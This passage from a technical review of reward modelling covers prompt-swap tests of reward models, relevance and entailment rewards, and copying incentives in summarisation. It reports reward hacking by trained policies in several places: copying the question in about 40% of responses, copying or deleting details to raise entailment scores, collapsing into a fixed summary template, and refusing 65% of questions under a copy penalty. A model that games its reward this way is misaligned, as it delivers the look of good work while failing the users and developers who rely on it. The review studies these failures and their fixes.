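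Averaging each response's reward over prompts would be simpler but can mislead. Mao and colleagues give an extreme example in which one response scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. Rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so averaging preferences is safer than averaging rewards.

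How the reward gap splits into prompt-free and prompt-related parts depends on the weight given to each prompt. If the developer's own model generated the responses, a prompt's weight can come from the probability that the model would produce both responses from it. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. If the original prompt had all the weight, the whole gap would count as prompt-free. They acknowledge that real reward models may not divide into a sum of the two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a reward. They use the prompt-free part only to choose training examples.

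At each step, the algorithm computes Δr₂ (chosen minus rejected) for the sampled pairs and trains on those below a threshold. The threshold is a moving average of the boundary that best divides recent values into two clusters. Pairs above it go back into the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. A large positive Δr₂ means the model already favours the chosen response regardless of the prompt, so training on the pair would either teach it little or strengthen that bias. A negative value means the model favours the rejected response when the prompt is ignored, and training on the pair corrects this.

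### How well the selection works

Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on RewardBench with ordinary training and 55.8% with their selection method. Both scores are low, and accuracy on Chat Hard was still only 31% with the selection method.

They then built a dataset that a model could fit well only by using the prompt. They copied half of the original comparisons, reversed the labels, and added a request for the longest or shortest possible response to each copied prompt so that the reversed label was correct. Ordinary training on the combined data gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% on the original comparisons alone, and the reward model developed a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected. The selection method reached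 51.6%, partly by favouring the original comparisons over the reversed copies. This result is therefore better evidence of resistance to a misleading shortcut than of learning to follow a length instruction.

The main experiments used ordinary preference data and Llama-3-8B. The table compares the selection method with standard training and with RRM, which adds borrowed responses. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates.

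| Reward model training | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2, DPO policy | AlpacaEval 2, best of 4 | AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 30.5% | 33.2% | 35.8% |
| RRM | 0.77 | 39.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Selection by prompt-free gap | 0.82 | 40.6% | 38.5% | 44.7% |

The RewardBench column comes from reward models trained on 300,000 mixed comparisons, while the policies used separate reward models trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the RewardBench averages were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. Selection beats RRM throughout, but for DPO policies it leads by only about one percentage point, while both methods beat ordinary training by at least nine points.

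### Recovering the prompt from the response

A response that serves its prompt should contain enough information to work out roughly what the prompt was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They train a small decoder to predict the prompt's embedding (its numerical representation inside a language model) from a representation of the response. The prediction error, s, is low when the prompt is easy to recover. They train the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, reasoning that the request is common to all four responses, while padding and flattery vary and tend to average out.

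The error then enters the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k (s⁺ − s⁻) )

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses, and k sets the strength of the signal. If the prompt is easier to recover from the chosen response, the added term is negative, and the model must widen the gap between its rewards for the two responses to reach the same loss. If the prompt is harder to recover from the chosen response, the term is positive and the model learns less from the pair. The reward that minimises this loss is the ordinary reward minus k·s, which penalises responses from which the prompt is hard to recover.

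In tests, the decoder recovered the prompt with less error from the original response than from a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The error predicted which response people had preferred only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds information the human labels lack. The result also means that the error does not measure quality, and they warn that it may reward a relevant but false answer. Their theory assumes that padding and tone are unrelated to the request, an assumption that fails when a user asks for a long or flattering answer.

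On RewardBench, the signal raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% that Lu and colleagues obtained with RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM had the better weighted average, 75.5% against 74.5%. In the original RRM experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the method improved safety and worsened reasoning, but in Lu and colleagues' replication with the 9-billion-parameter model, safety fell by nearly nine points and reasoning rose by more than eight. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a different kind of reward model, which may explain the difference. RRM improved the overall score in both replications, but its effect on any one category is hard to predict.

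Lu and colleagues also tested for mild drift, which is harder to detect than a response borrowed from another prompt. They wrote two long versions of each preferred response, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly from it while staying polite and fluent. On helpfulness prompts, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. The repaired model did so 64.2% of the time.

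The repair lowers safety accuracy, because a refusal often looks off-topic next to an answer that complies with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues switched the signal off in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

### A reward for relevance

All these repairs keep human comparisons as the source of the reward. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Preference-free Alignment Learning with Regularized Relevance Reward*, asked whether relevance could replace them. Their first test used 530 requests of the form "Please tell me about X", where X was an obscure person, place or thing. Each request had a relevant answer that stated one short fact about X and an irrelevant answer that was a long passage about something else.

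| Model | Chose the short relevant answer |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-RM | 45.1% |
| OASST-RM | 52.6% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 58.9% |
| UltraRM-13B | 59.8% |
| Contriever | 100% |

The first four are reward models trained on preference data, and guessing would give 50%. Contriever is a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query, and it is less than a hundredth the size of UltraRM. The relevant answer repeats the name in the request and the irrelevant one is about something else, which makes Contriever's perfect score less impressive and the reward models' failure more striking. Contriever was also barely above chance at predicting human preferences on two standard datasets, with 54% and 56%.

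The test varies relevance and length together, so it cannot show that these reward models ignore relevance altogether. They may detect the change of subject but give more weight to length and detail. Either way, a policy trained on them can get a higher reward for a long answer to the wrong question than for a short answer to the right one.

Kim and Seo then used relevance as the whole reward. Contriever turns the prompt and the response into vectors, and the reward is their dot product, which is large when the texts are similar. PPO training raised the policy's relevance from 4.94 to 8.06, as measured by a separate relevance model, but shortened its answers from 173 tokens to 69. Its win rate against the model it started from, as judged by GPT-4, was only 20%. About 40% of its responses were copies of the question.

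This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not achieve what its designers wanted. A relevance score based on similarity to the question is also a single-attribute reward, and repeating the question maximizes it. The policy therefore repeated its prompts instead of answering them.

Their remedy, the regularised relevance reward, multiplies relevance by terms that make copying unprofitable. For an open-ended request the reward is

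R³ = relevance to the prompt × (number of words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)

Multiplying by length removes the advantage of very short answers, but when Kim and Seo tried this without the third factor, which penalizes repetition, the policy learned to repeat itself. The third factor cancels the gain from repeating text. Copying a ten-word question once gives a length factor of 0.1 and a repetition factor of 1. Copying it 15 times raises the length factor to 1.5, but only 10 of the 148 three-word sequences are distinct, so the product of the two factors is still about 0.1. For a normal 150-word answer with few repeated phrases, the product is nearly 1.5.

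Extra length doesn't make a response better when the question has a definite answer, so for these questions the reward drops the length factor and measures the response's similarity to a reference answer rather than to the prompt. It keeps the same check on repetition. GPT-4 sorted the requests into the two types, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

The combined reward worked much better than relevance alone. The policy trained on it beat its starting model 76.9% of the time on Vicuna-Bench, compared with 73.8% for a policy trained on UltraRM, and scored higher on MT-Bench, 4.4 against 4.2. The UltraRM policy did better on AlpacaEval, 28.0% against 23.4%. The new reward used no preference data, but it needed example answers and GPT-4's sorting. Kim and Seo also checked individual sentences in the policies' responses and found that, after PPO training,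 irrelevant sentences became more common as responses got longer, but less so with the new reward than with UltraRM.

Later work has found more weak spots in reward models trained on preferences. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits the reward, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Eight reward models failed severely on particular patterns. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its internal representation of the text by a fixed vector. *HARVE* removes the directions associated with hacked responses from that vector, which requires no retraining. This made all eight models more robust without reducing their general accuracy.

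### Reward models that do penalise a wrong prompt

The strongest evidence against the idea that reward models neglect the prompt comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*. They also swapped prompts, but looked at each response's score rather than the gap between two responses' scores. They scored each response in HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, under its own prompt, four random prompts, and three related prompts that asked for something else. They reported how far the score dropped under the other prompts, in standard deviations of the model's normal scores.

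| Reward model | Average drop, random prompt | Average drop, related prompt | Own prompt scored highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |

These effects are large. If scores followed a bell curve, an average response that lost three standard deviations would score below almost every response paired with its correct prompt. On HelpSteer, an earlier set of ratings, 13 models showed drops between 1.19 and 3.95. The drop comes from the mismatch between prompt and response, not from some prompts attracting higher scores in general. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the responses with one fixed polite reply, the original prompt scored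 highest only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five prompts.

Both findings can be true, because a test based on gaps cannot detect a change that affects both responses equally. Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 6 and 4 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall by five points, so they depend on the prompt. But the gap is still 2, so Mao and colleagues' prompt-swap test would show no change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the same point about gap-based tests. They did not score QRM-Llama3-8B, however, so this explanation fits both results but has not been confirmed on a single model.

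The comparison that matters for training is between on-topic and off-topic responses to the same prompt. The average drop in score when responses are paired with the wrong prompts is also evidence about this comparison. If the wrong prompts are drawn at random from one dataset, pairing each response with another prompt produces the same kinds of mismatches as pairing each prompt with another response. For a typical prompt, a response taken from another prompt should therefore score well below the original response. A policy that cut abruptly to a wedding party would probably lose reward with most of these models, although it did not with the sentiment reward.

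The policy is less protected when both responses are on topic. If two responses were about the funeral and one contradicted the opening, both would avoid the penalty for a wrong prompt, and the choice between them would depend on the gap. Related prompts produce smaller drops than random ones for every model in the table, and the 50% result for mild drift suggests that the penalty can disappear when the drift is small.

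Kim and Seo's results are harder to reconcile with these, since their irrelevant answers were about the wrong subject entirely. None of their four reward models is among the 18 released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored, so newer models may be better. Kim and Seo also compared a one-line fact with a full passage, and a reward model can penalize irrelevance heavily and still score the passage higher because it is longer.

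The penalty for a wrong prompt also depends on the set-up and the training method. Removing the end-of-text marker reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the models in the table. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations after training on individual ratings and about 2.0 after training on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. This suggests that where a developer has ratings, they are a useful alternative to comparisons.

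RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, tests relevance more directly. Its Focus subset measures whether a reward model picks the good, on-topic answer to an ordinary request over worse alternatives. All the answers are to the same prompt, so the test is closer to the choice that matters in training than swapping prompts is. However, it cannot show why a model picked the right answer. If the on-topic answers are also better written, a model could do well by preferring good writing regardless of the prompt.

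### Accuracy across prompts

The main purpose of *Poolwise* was to test reward models as filters. Developers often score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones for training, which requires comparing scores across prompts. RewardBench doesn't test this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on 1,123 prompts, keeping the top 30% of responses according to each. One version had learned to match the average human rating for each prompt, while the other had learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The second was slightly more accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were 0.118 points worse on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who relies on benchmark accuracy could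 therefore choose the worse reward model for finding faithful training examples.

The researchers tried to correct the scores of six released reward models by subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from 12 separate responses. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The part of the score shared by all responses to a prompt therefore carried useful information, even though the pairwise loss does not constrain that part.

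### From reward models to the policies they train

Most of this evidence concerns how accurately a reward model scores existing text. Training pushes a policy toward text that scores well, including kinds of text that appear in no benchmark. This can go badly wrong, as it did with the question-copying policy, even though Contriever had a perfect score on Kim and Seo's relevance test before they used it as a reward.

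Gains in reward model accuracy also don't reliably improve the policy. Lu and colleagues improved accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6 points, which raised the length-controlled win rate of best-of-8 selection by 1.6 points but left the ordinary win rate at 41.0%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with original and corrected scores. The two filters kept substantially different examples, but neither judge they used preferred one policy over the other.

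Even where policies improved, the evaluations mostly did not measure faithfulness. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench record a judge's overall opinion of an answer, which may rise because the answer is shorter, clearer or better informed. A direct test would train two policies that differ only in their reward model, then count the sentences in their responses that are off topic or contradict the prompt. Kim and Seo's sentence-level check comes closest, but it covers relevance and not contradiction.

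## Rewarding summaries that their source supports

Summarisation is the simplest setting for a direct faithfulness reward. The prompt contains the whole source, so entailment is the right standard, and a classifier can check it without human labels. But a policy can also meet this standard by copying sentences from the source or leaving most of it out.

### From classifier to reward

A program first splits the summary into claims, or more simply into sentences. An entailment classifier reads the source with one claim at a time and outputs three probabilities, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. The program then combines these into a score:

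score of a claim = w_ent · P_ent + w_neu · P_neu + w_con · P_con

Finally, it averages the scores into one reward for the summary or gives each claim its own reward. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses this formula, averaged over sentences, with a large negative weight on contradiction. The score there guides a search while the model writes, but it could also serve as a training reward.

Suppose the source is "The council closed Marsh Lane bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." The table shows scores for three possible claims, using invented but typical probabilities.

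| Claim | P_ent, P_neu, P_con | Entailment reward (log P_ent) | Contradiction penalty (−P_con) | Weights of 1, 0 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers found cracks in the bridge. | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| The bridge is 90 years old. | 0.05, 0.93, 0.02 | −3.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| The council kept the bridge open. | 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 | −4.61 | −0.95 | −1.89 |

The two simple designs give different scores to the claim about the bridge's age, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The contradiction penalty gives it almost the same score as the supported claim, so a policy trained on this penalty could go on inventing ages, names and prices. The entailment reward scores it nearly as low as a contradiction, which suits a summary.

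The reward also depends on how the program combines the scores. If a summary contains the first two claims, its average entailment probability is about 0.51. Deleting the bridge's age raises the average to 0.96, as the designer intended, but adding another safe claim also raises it, to 0.66, even if the age stays in. If the reward consists only of a penalty for contradictions, an empty summary gets the best possible score. If the classifier judges the whole summary at once, a single invented age can cause it to label the whole summary neutral, and the supported claims lose their reward too. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but it requires more classifier calls and a reliable way to split the text into claims.

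Long sources are also a problem because many classifiers were trained on short passages. *Self-Correcting RAG* compares each sentence with several extracts and keeps the best score. This works for entailment, since one supporting extract is enough, but it weakens the contradiction penalty because a sentence that one extract contradicts can still get a score near zero from an unrelated extract. Designers can preserve the penalty by taking the highest contradiction probability separately.

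Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, based their entailment reward on comparing each generated sentence with the human-written reference summary instead of the full article, which was longer and worked less well when they tried it. This reward treats a claim as unsupported if the reference leaves it out, even when the article supports it. Training on it raised the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%. Their best model alternated batches between the entailment reward and a reward for including important words from the reference.

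### Training against the source itself

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran the central experiment in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier work had found that the articles entailed only about 20% of these sentences. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported facts.

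The researchers started from such a model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, and trained it with

reward = (1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · log( π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) )

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The classifier, also an 11-billion-parameter T5, judged the complete summary, and the policy received the entailment reward at the final token. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so scoring claims separately would have added little.

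Three raters then judged each of 100 summaries, with instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the desired property.

| Model | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | Concise, by raters | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, on entailed summaries only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
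| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The human ratings are better evidence than the classifier scores in the first column, because the same classifier supplied the reward. In the human ratings, the share of supported summaries roughly doubled. Using the classifier to filter the training data helped much less. The two reward-trained models also differed in sampling temperature (how randomly they chose words), so the gap between them isn't due to α alone.

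The classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters did. Part of the gap comes from the strict instructions, but the remaining errors point to a weakness in the reward. A majority of raters found 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported. Of these, 28 failed because they added a small detail such as a name, number, place or job. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but that the article did not mention. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on facts memorised in training. Even a perfect contradiction penalty would have missed most of the errors, since only five of the 39 summaries contradicted their article.

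Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose classification had flipped during training with α = 0.2, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving details out or making them less specific. More raters nevertheless found the shorter summaries salient, perhaps because an invented detail in a single sentence takes space from a real one.

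With the same settings, a 220-million-parameter policy raised its reward by making its summaries too short, about half the length of the references. Summaries from the 770-million-parameter and 11-billion-parameter versions changed only slightly in length.

On Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues compared their method with a policy trained on human comparisons, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The classifier accepted 99.4% of the summaries from the entailment-trained policy and 94.6% of those from the policy trained on human comparisons, while the supervised model had already reached 94.1%. The entailment-trained policy also scored higher on a separate measure based on question answering, at 77.6 against 74.2. Its summaries were shorter, averaging 27 tokens against 37.

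### Tests on newer models

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) also uses XSum and Reddit posts, but with a different training method. In early trials that used consistency scores directly as rewards, the policies often lost their earlier abilities unless both the policy and the scoring model were large. This agrees with the failure of Roit and colleagues' smallest model.

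They switched to preference pairs. The model writes two very similar summaries of a source, so that their differences are more likely to be factual than stylistic. Two automatic measures then score both summaries, one by similarity to the source and the other by entailment. If the two measures favor different summaries, the pair is discarded, which happened to 27% to 37% of pairs. DPO trains the model on the rest. The table gives scores on AlignScore, a consistency measure not used in training.

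| Model | XSum, before and after | Reddit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BART, 406 million parameters | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 |

Every model changed in the same direction as in the earlier result, but the two newer models had less room to improve. Training on general human preferences lowered the score on Reddit posts for all three models that Ye and colleagues tested, including drops of 11.8 points for BART and 1.2 for LLaMA, so a reward for overall quality evidently can't replace one that checks the summary against its source.

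The results for overall quality were less encouraging than Roit and colleagues' ratings. When asked to weigh informativeness and readability as well as consistency, ChatGPT preferred the new models' summaries to the original models' only 39% to 51% of the time. In its explanations, it favoured summaries with more detail, some of which Ye and colleagues considered excessive. They had no human raters, so it is unknown whether people would find too little detail in the new models' summaries.

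### Why copying pays

Copying is the typical side effect of rewarding support, because a copied sentence is almost always supported by its source. It can appear even without an entailment classifier. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the reward came from 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions did not mention copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

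The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only supported statements. When they started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the policy copied only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed their meaning. The differences are large, though the samples are small.

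The policy copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying was the easiest way to be accurate, and that some labellers may have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to either policy's summaries.

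Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a formula for the incentive, based on answers to questions about documents. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, and let s_c and s_a be the probabilities that a copied sentence and an original one are supported. The average reward for supported sentences is then

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

If the document supports 98% of copied sentences and 80% of original ones, the reward is 0.80 + 0.18ρ, where ρ is the fraction of sentences that are copied. A policy can raise its reward from 0.80 to 0.98 by copying every sentence, without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own.

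A rise in faithfulness scores could therefore come entirely from copying. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) tested this by fine-tuning four summarisers on training data with different amounts of copying, without otherwise trying to improve faithfulness. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, annotators rated the output of the model that copied least 71.8% faithful and that of the model that copied most 89.2%. The share of words taken from the source was 50% for the first model and 87% for the second.

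These four models show how much copying alone can increase faithfulness. Two published methods for improving faithfulness scored 86.3% and 87.2% on Gigaword, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary summariser. But they also copied more words from the source, and a straight line between the two nearest of the four models would predict at least as much faithfulness at the same level of copying.

Copying seems to explain only a small part of Roit and colleagues' gain. The share of summary words found in the article rose by only six percentage points, from 69% to 75%, and the copied stretches remained very short. If faithfulness rose with overlap at the rate seen on Gigaword, six more points of overlap would add about three points of faithfulness, but human-rated support rose by 29 points. This comparison is rough because the datasets and rating questions differ.

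### A summariser trained too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality improved at first, then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labellers' preferences.

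The most heavily trained policy, about 250 nats from the reference model, summarised Reddit posts using one template. In it, somebody "stubbornly" does or puts off something despite an attempted compromise, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a plea such as "pls halp". *Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that the misspellings also recur, including "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise".

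Unlike the policy that collapsed to wedding parties, this one still used its prompt. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge mentioned a stubborn landlord, and Stiennon and colleagues observe that the summaries reflect "the rough gist of the post". But the template also added content. Six of the eight published samples mention an attempted compromise, while none of the human-written summaries beside them do. Some of these compromises may appear in the full posts, but an entailment reward would at least discourage the policy from adding the others.

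### Making copying less profitable

Pham and colleagues tried to reduce copying by subtracting a penalty for copied text from the reward. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this cut copying from 39% of words to 12%, but the model refused to answer 65% of questions, up from 6%. A KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but answers became shorter and refusals more than doubled. Without either penalty, copying rose to 73% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. If copying no longer raises the reward, a policy can still avoid unsupported sentences by writing fewer sentences.

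Their own method gives a sentence credit only if most of its words lie outside copied runs of five or more words, the documents support it, and the question alone does not already imply it. The training algorithm compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no benefit from appearing in a good answer. In the median test, the method cut the error rate of original sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. However, it treats a close paraphrase as original, and it makes models less likely to decline when the documents contain no answer. Applying it to summaries would also require replacing the check against the question.

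Ladhak and colleagues instead select among finished summaries. For each source, four models write candidates with different amounts of copying, and a classifier tuned on human judgements picks the least copied candidate that it classifies as faithful. On Gigaword, the share of words taken from the source fell from 76% to 65%, while faithfulness rose from 83.3% to 84.2%. When human judgements were used to select the summaries, faithfulness reached 98% with even less copying, so a good candidate nearly always existed but the classifier often missed it. The method requires four summarisers and several hundred annotated summaries.

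A compromise that takes fewer resources is to extract relevant passages and then rewrite them. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that pure extraction was the most faithful method in its tests, but extraction followed by rewriting came close and matched the reference answers better.

### Paying for what the summary includes

A summary can be accurate but nearly useless. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, an untrained model summarised a post by a Reddit user who had forgotten to give a new boss the schedule from another job and asked how to make amends. The model wrote, "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." Labellers gave the summary 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

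A stronger KL penalty keeps summaries closer to their original length, but in Roit and colleagues' experiments, human raters judged summaries from the policy with the stronger penalty to be much less well supported by their sources. Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the entailment score by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's length. This removes the advantage of very short sentences, but it requires a reference and rewards padding once the summary is longer than the reference.

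Another approach is to reward the information that a summary preserves. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains summarisers to condense an AI agent's past activity, hides blocks of the original history and has a model reconstruct them with the help of the summary. A judge scores each reconstruction for precision, the share of it that the original supports, and recall, the share of the original that it recovers. The reward is

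R = average of (recall + precision) − λ · (summary length / maximum length)

The vague summary of the Reddit post would score poorly on recall because nobody could recover the two jobs or the missing schedule from it. The length penalty is necessary because the easiest way to preserve everything is to leave the source at full length. This design requires extra model calls for every summary, and the developer has to choose λ. If λ is too high, the design again rewards very short summaries.

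*MaxIM* (2026), which also trains summarisers for multi-step tasks, combines a score for sufficiency (how well the summary keeps the information needed later) with a smaller one for consistency. It adjusts both scores so that a summary as good as the starting model's earns zero. Otherwise, a policy could collect reward by making a task last longer and writing more summaries.

Entailment rewards encourage short summaries, whereas reward models trained on human comparisons tend to favour longer ones. When labellers edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A developer could use such a reward model to offset the brevity, at the risk of rewarding unnecessary detail.

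### Loss of emotional tone

Tests for entailment and contradiction don't detect when a summary weakens what its source expresses. If a post describes its writer as terrified, it usually follows that the writer is worried, so an entailment reward does not penalize a summary that says "worried".

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of flattening after training on human preferences. Sentiment varied 30% to 40% less across the reward-trained model's summaries of emotional Reddit posts and news articles than across a supervised model's. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the reward-trained ones more neutral, giving them an average expressiveness score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the supervised model's.

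The researchers attribute the flattening of sentiment mainly to the KL penalty, but their results make this doubtful. Sentiment variance fell from 0.184 to 0.073 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.20, moving further from the supervised reference model's 0.210. A stronger penalty should have kept the policy closer to the reference model. The flattening may be real, since the annotators also noticed it, but its cause needs an independent test.

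To fix this, they relaxed the penalty on emotional words. This raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158 and the annotators' average score to 2.9, with little change in how closely the summaries matched the references. Relaxing the penalty only gives the policy more freedom in choosing emotional words. A reward that compared the summary's tone with the source's would address the problem more directly, because it would also discourage emotion that the source doesn't contain.

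## Penalising contradiction in personas, conversations and stories

Unlike a summariser, a chatbot that plays a character or a model that continues a story has to say things its prompt doesn't contain. Persona-Chat is a dataset of about 11,000 conversations between people who each played a character described in four or five sentences. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran an entailment classifier on the human replies. It classed 48% as following from the description, about 1% as contradicting it, and the rest as neutral, as greetings and questions usually are. A reward that required entailment would therefore penalise about half of what people say in character. Penalising only contradiction would avoid this, but would let a policy say nothing about its character.

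### Many facts and indirect contradictions

The text that a reply must agree with also grows as the conversation goes on. Suppose a character has five facts in its description and speaks 30 lines. Checking each line against every fact takes 150 comparisons, and checking each against all the character's earlier lines takes another 435. More comparisons per line also make a false penalty more likely. The last line is checked against five facts and 29 earlier lines. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, that line has a 29% chance of an undeserved penalty.

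*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), which introduced the training data for most of the early methods, simplifies the problem by assuming that every contradiction lies within a pair of sentences. But "Tom is my brother", "Tom lives in Leeds" and "All my brothers live in Spain" cannot all be true, even though any two of them can. Other contradictions depend on background knowledge. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that says it isn't married yet, although its description mentions its husband.

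### Unlikelihood training

The early methods date from 2019 to 2023 and used models much smaller than today's. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, did without a reward and trained directly on examples of what a chatbot should not say. If y⁺ is an acceptable reply to the context x and y⁻ is a contradictory one, the loss is

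loss = −Σ_t log p( y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t ) − α Σ_t log( 1 − p( y⁻_t | x, y⁻_<t ) )

where t counts the words of each reply and y_<t stands for the words before word t. The first sum is ordinary imitation, which makes each word of the acceptable reply more likely. The second makes each word of the contradictory reply less likely, and α sets its strength. A word that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3α to the loss, while a word at 0.1 adds only about 0.1α. The pressure therefore fades once the model has stopped favouring the contradiction.

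The examples came from the Dialogue NLI dataset, which has about 310,000 labelled training pairs of Persona-Chat sentences, roughly a third of them contradictory. Before this training, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues say this is because a contradiction often repeats most of the words in the sentence it contradicts. After a sentence about working in real estate for 12 years, the model gave a near-copy that said "fifteen years" a slightly higher probability than a correct restatement.

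Unlikelihood training raised the figure from 18% to 78%, and from 37% to 70% when the model had a whole conversation as context. The model's ability to predict ordinary conversation hardly changed. But these tests measure how the model ranks replies that someone else wrote, so they don't show how often it contradicts itself in its own replies.

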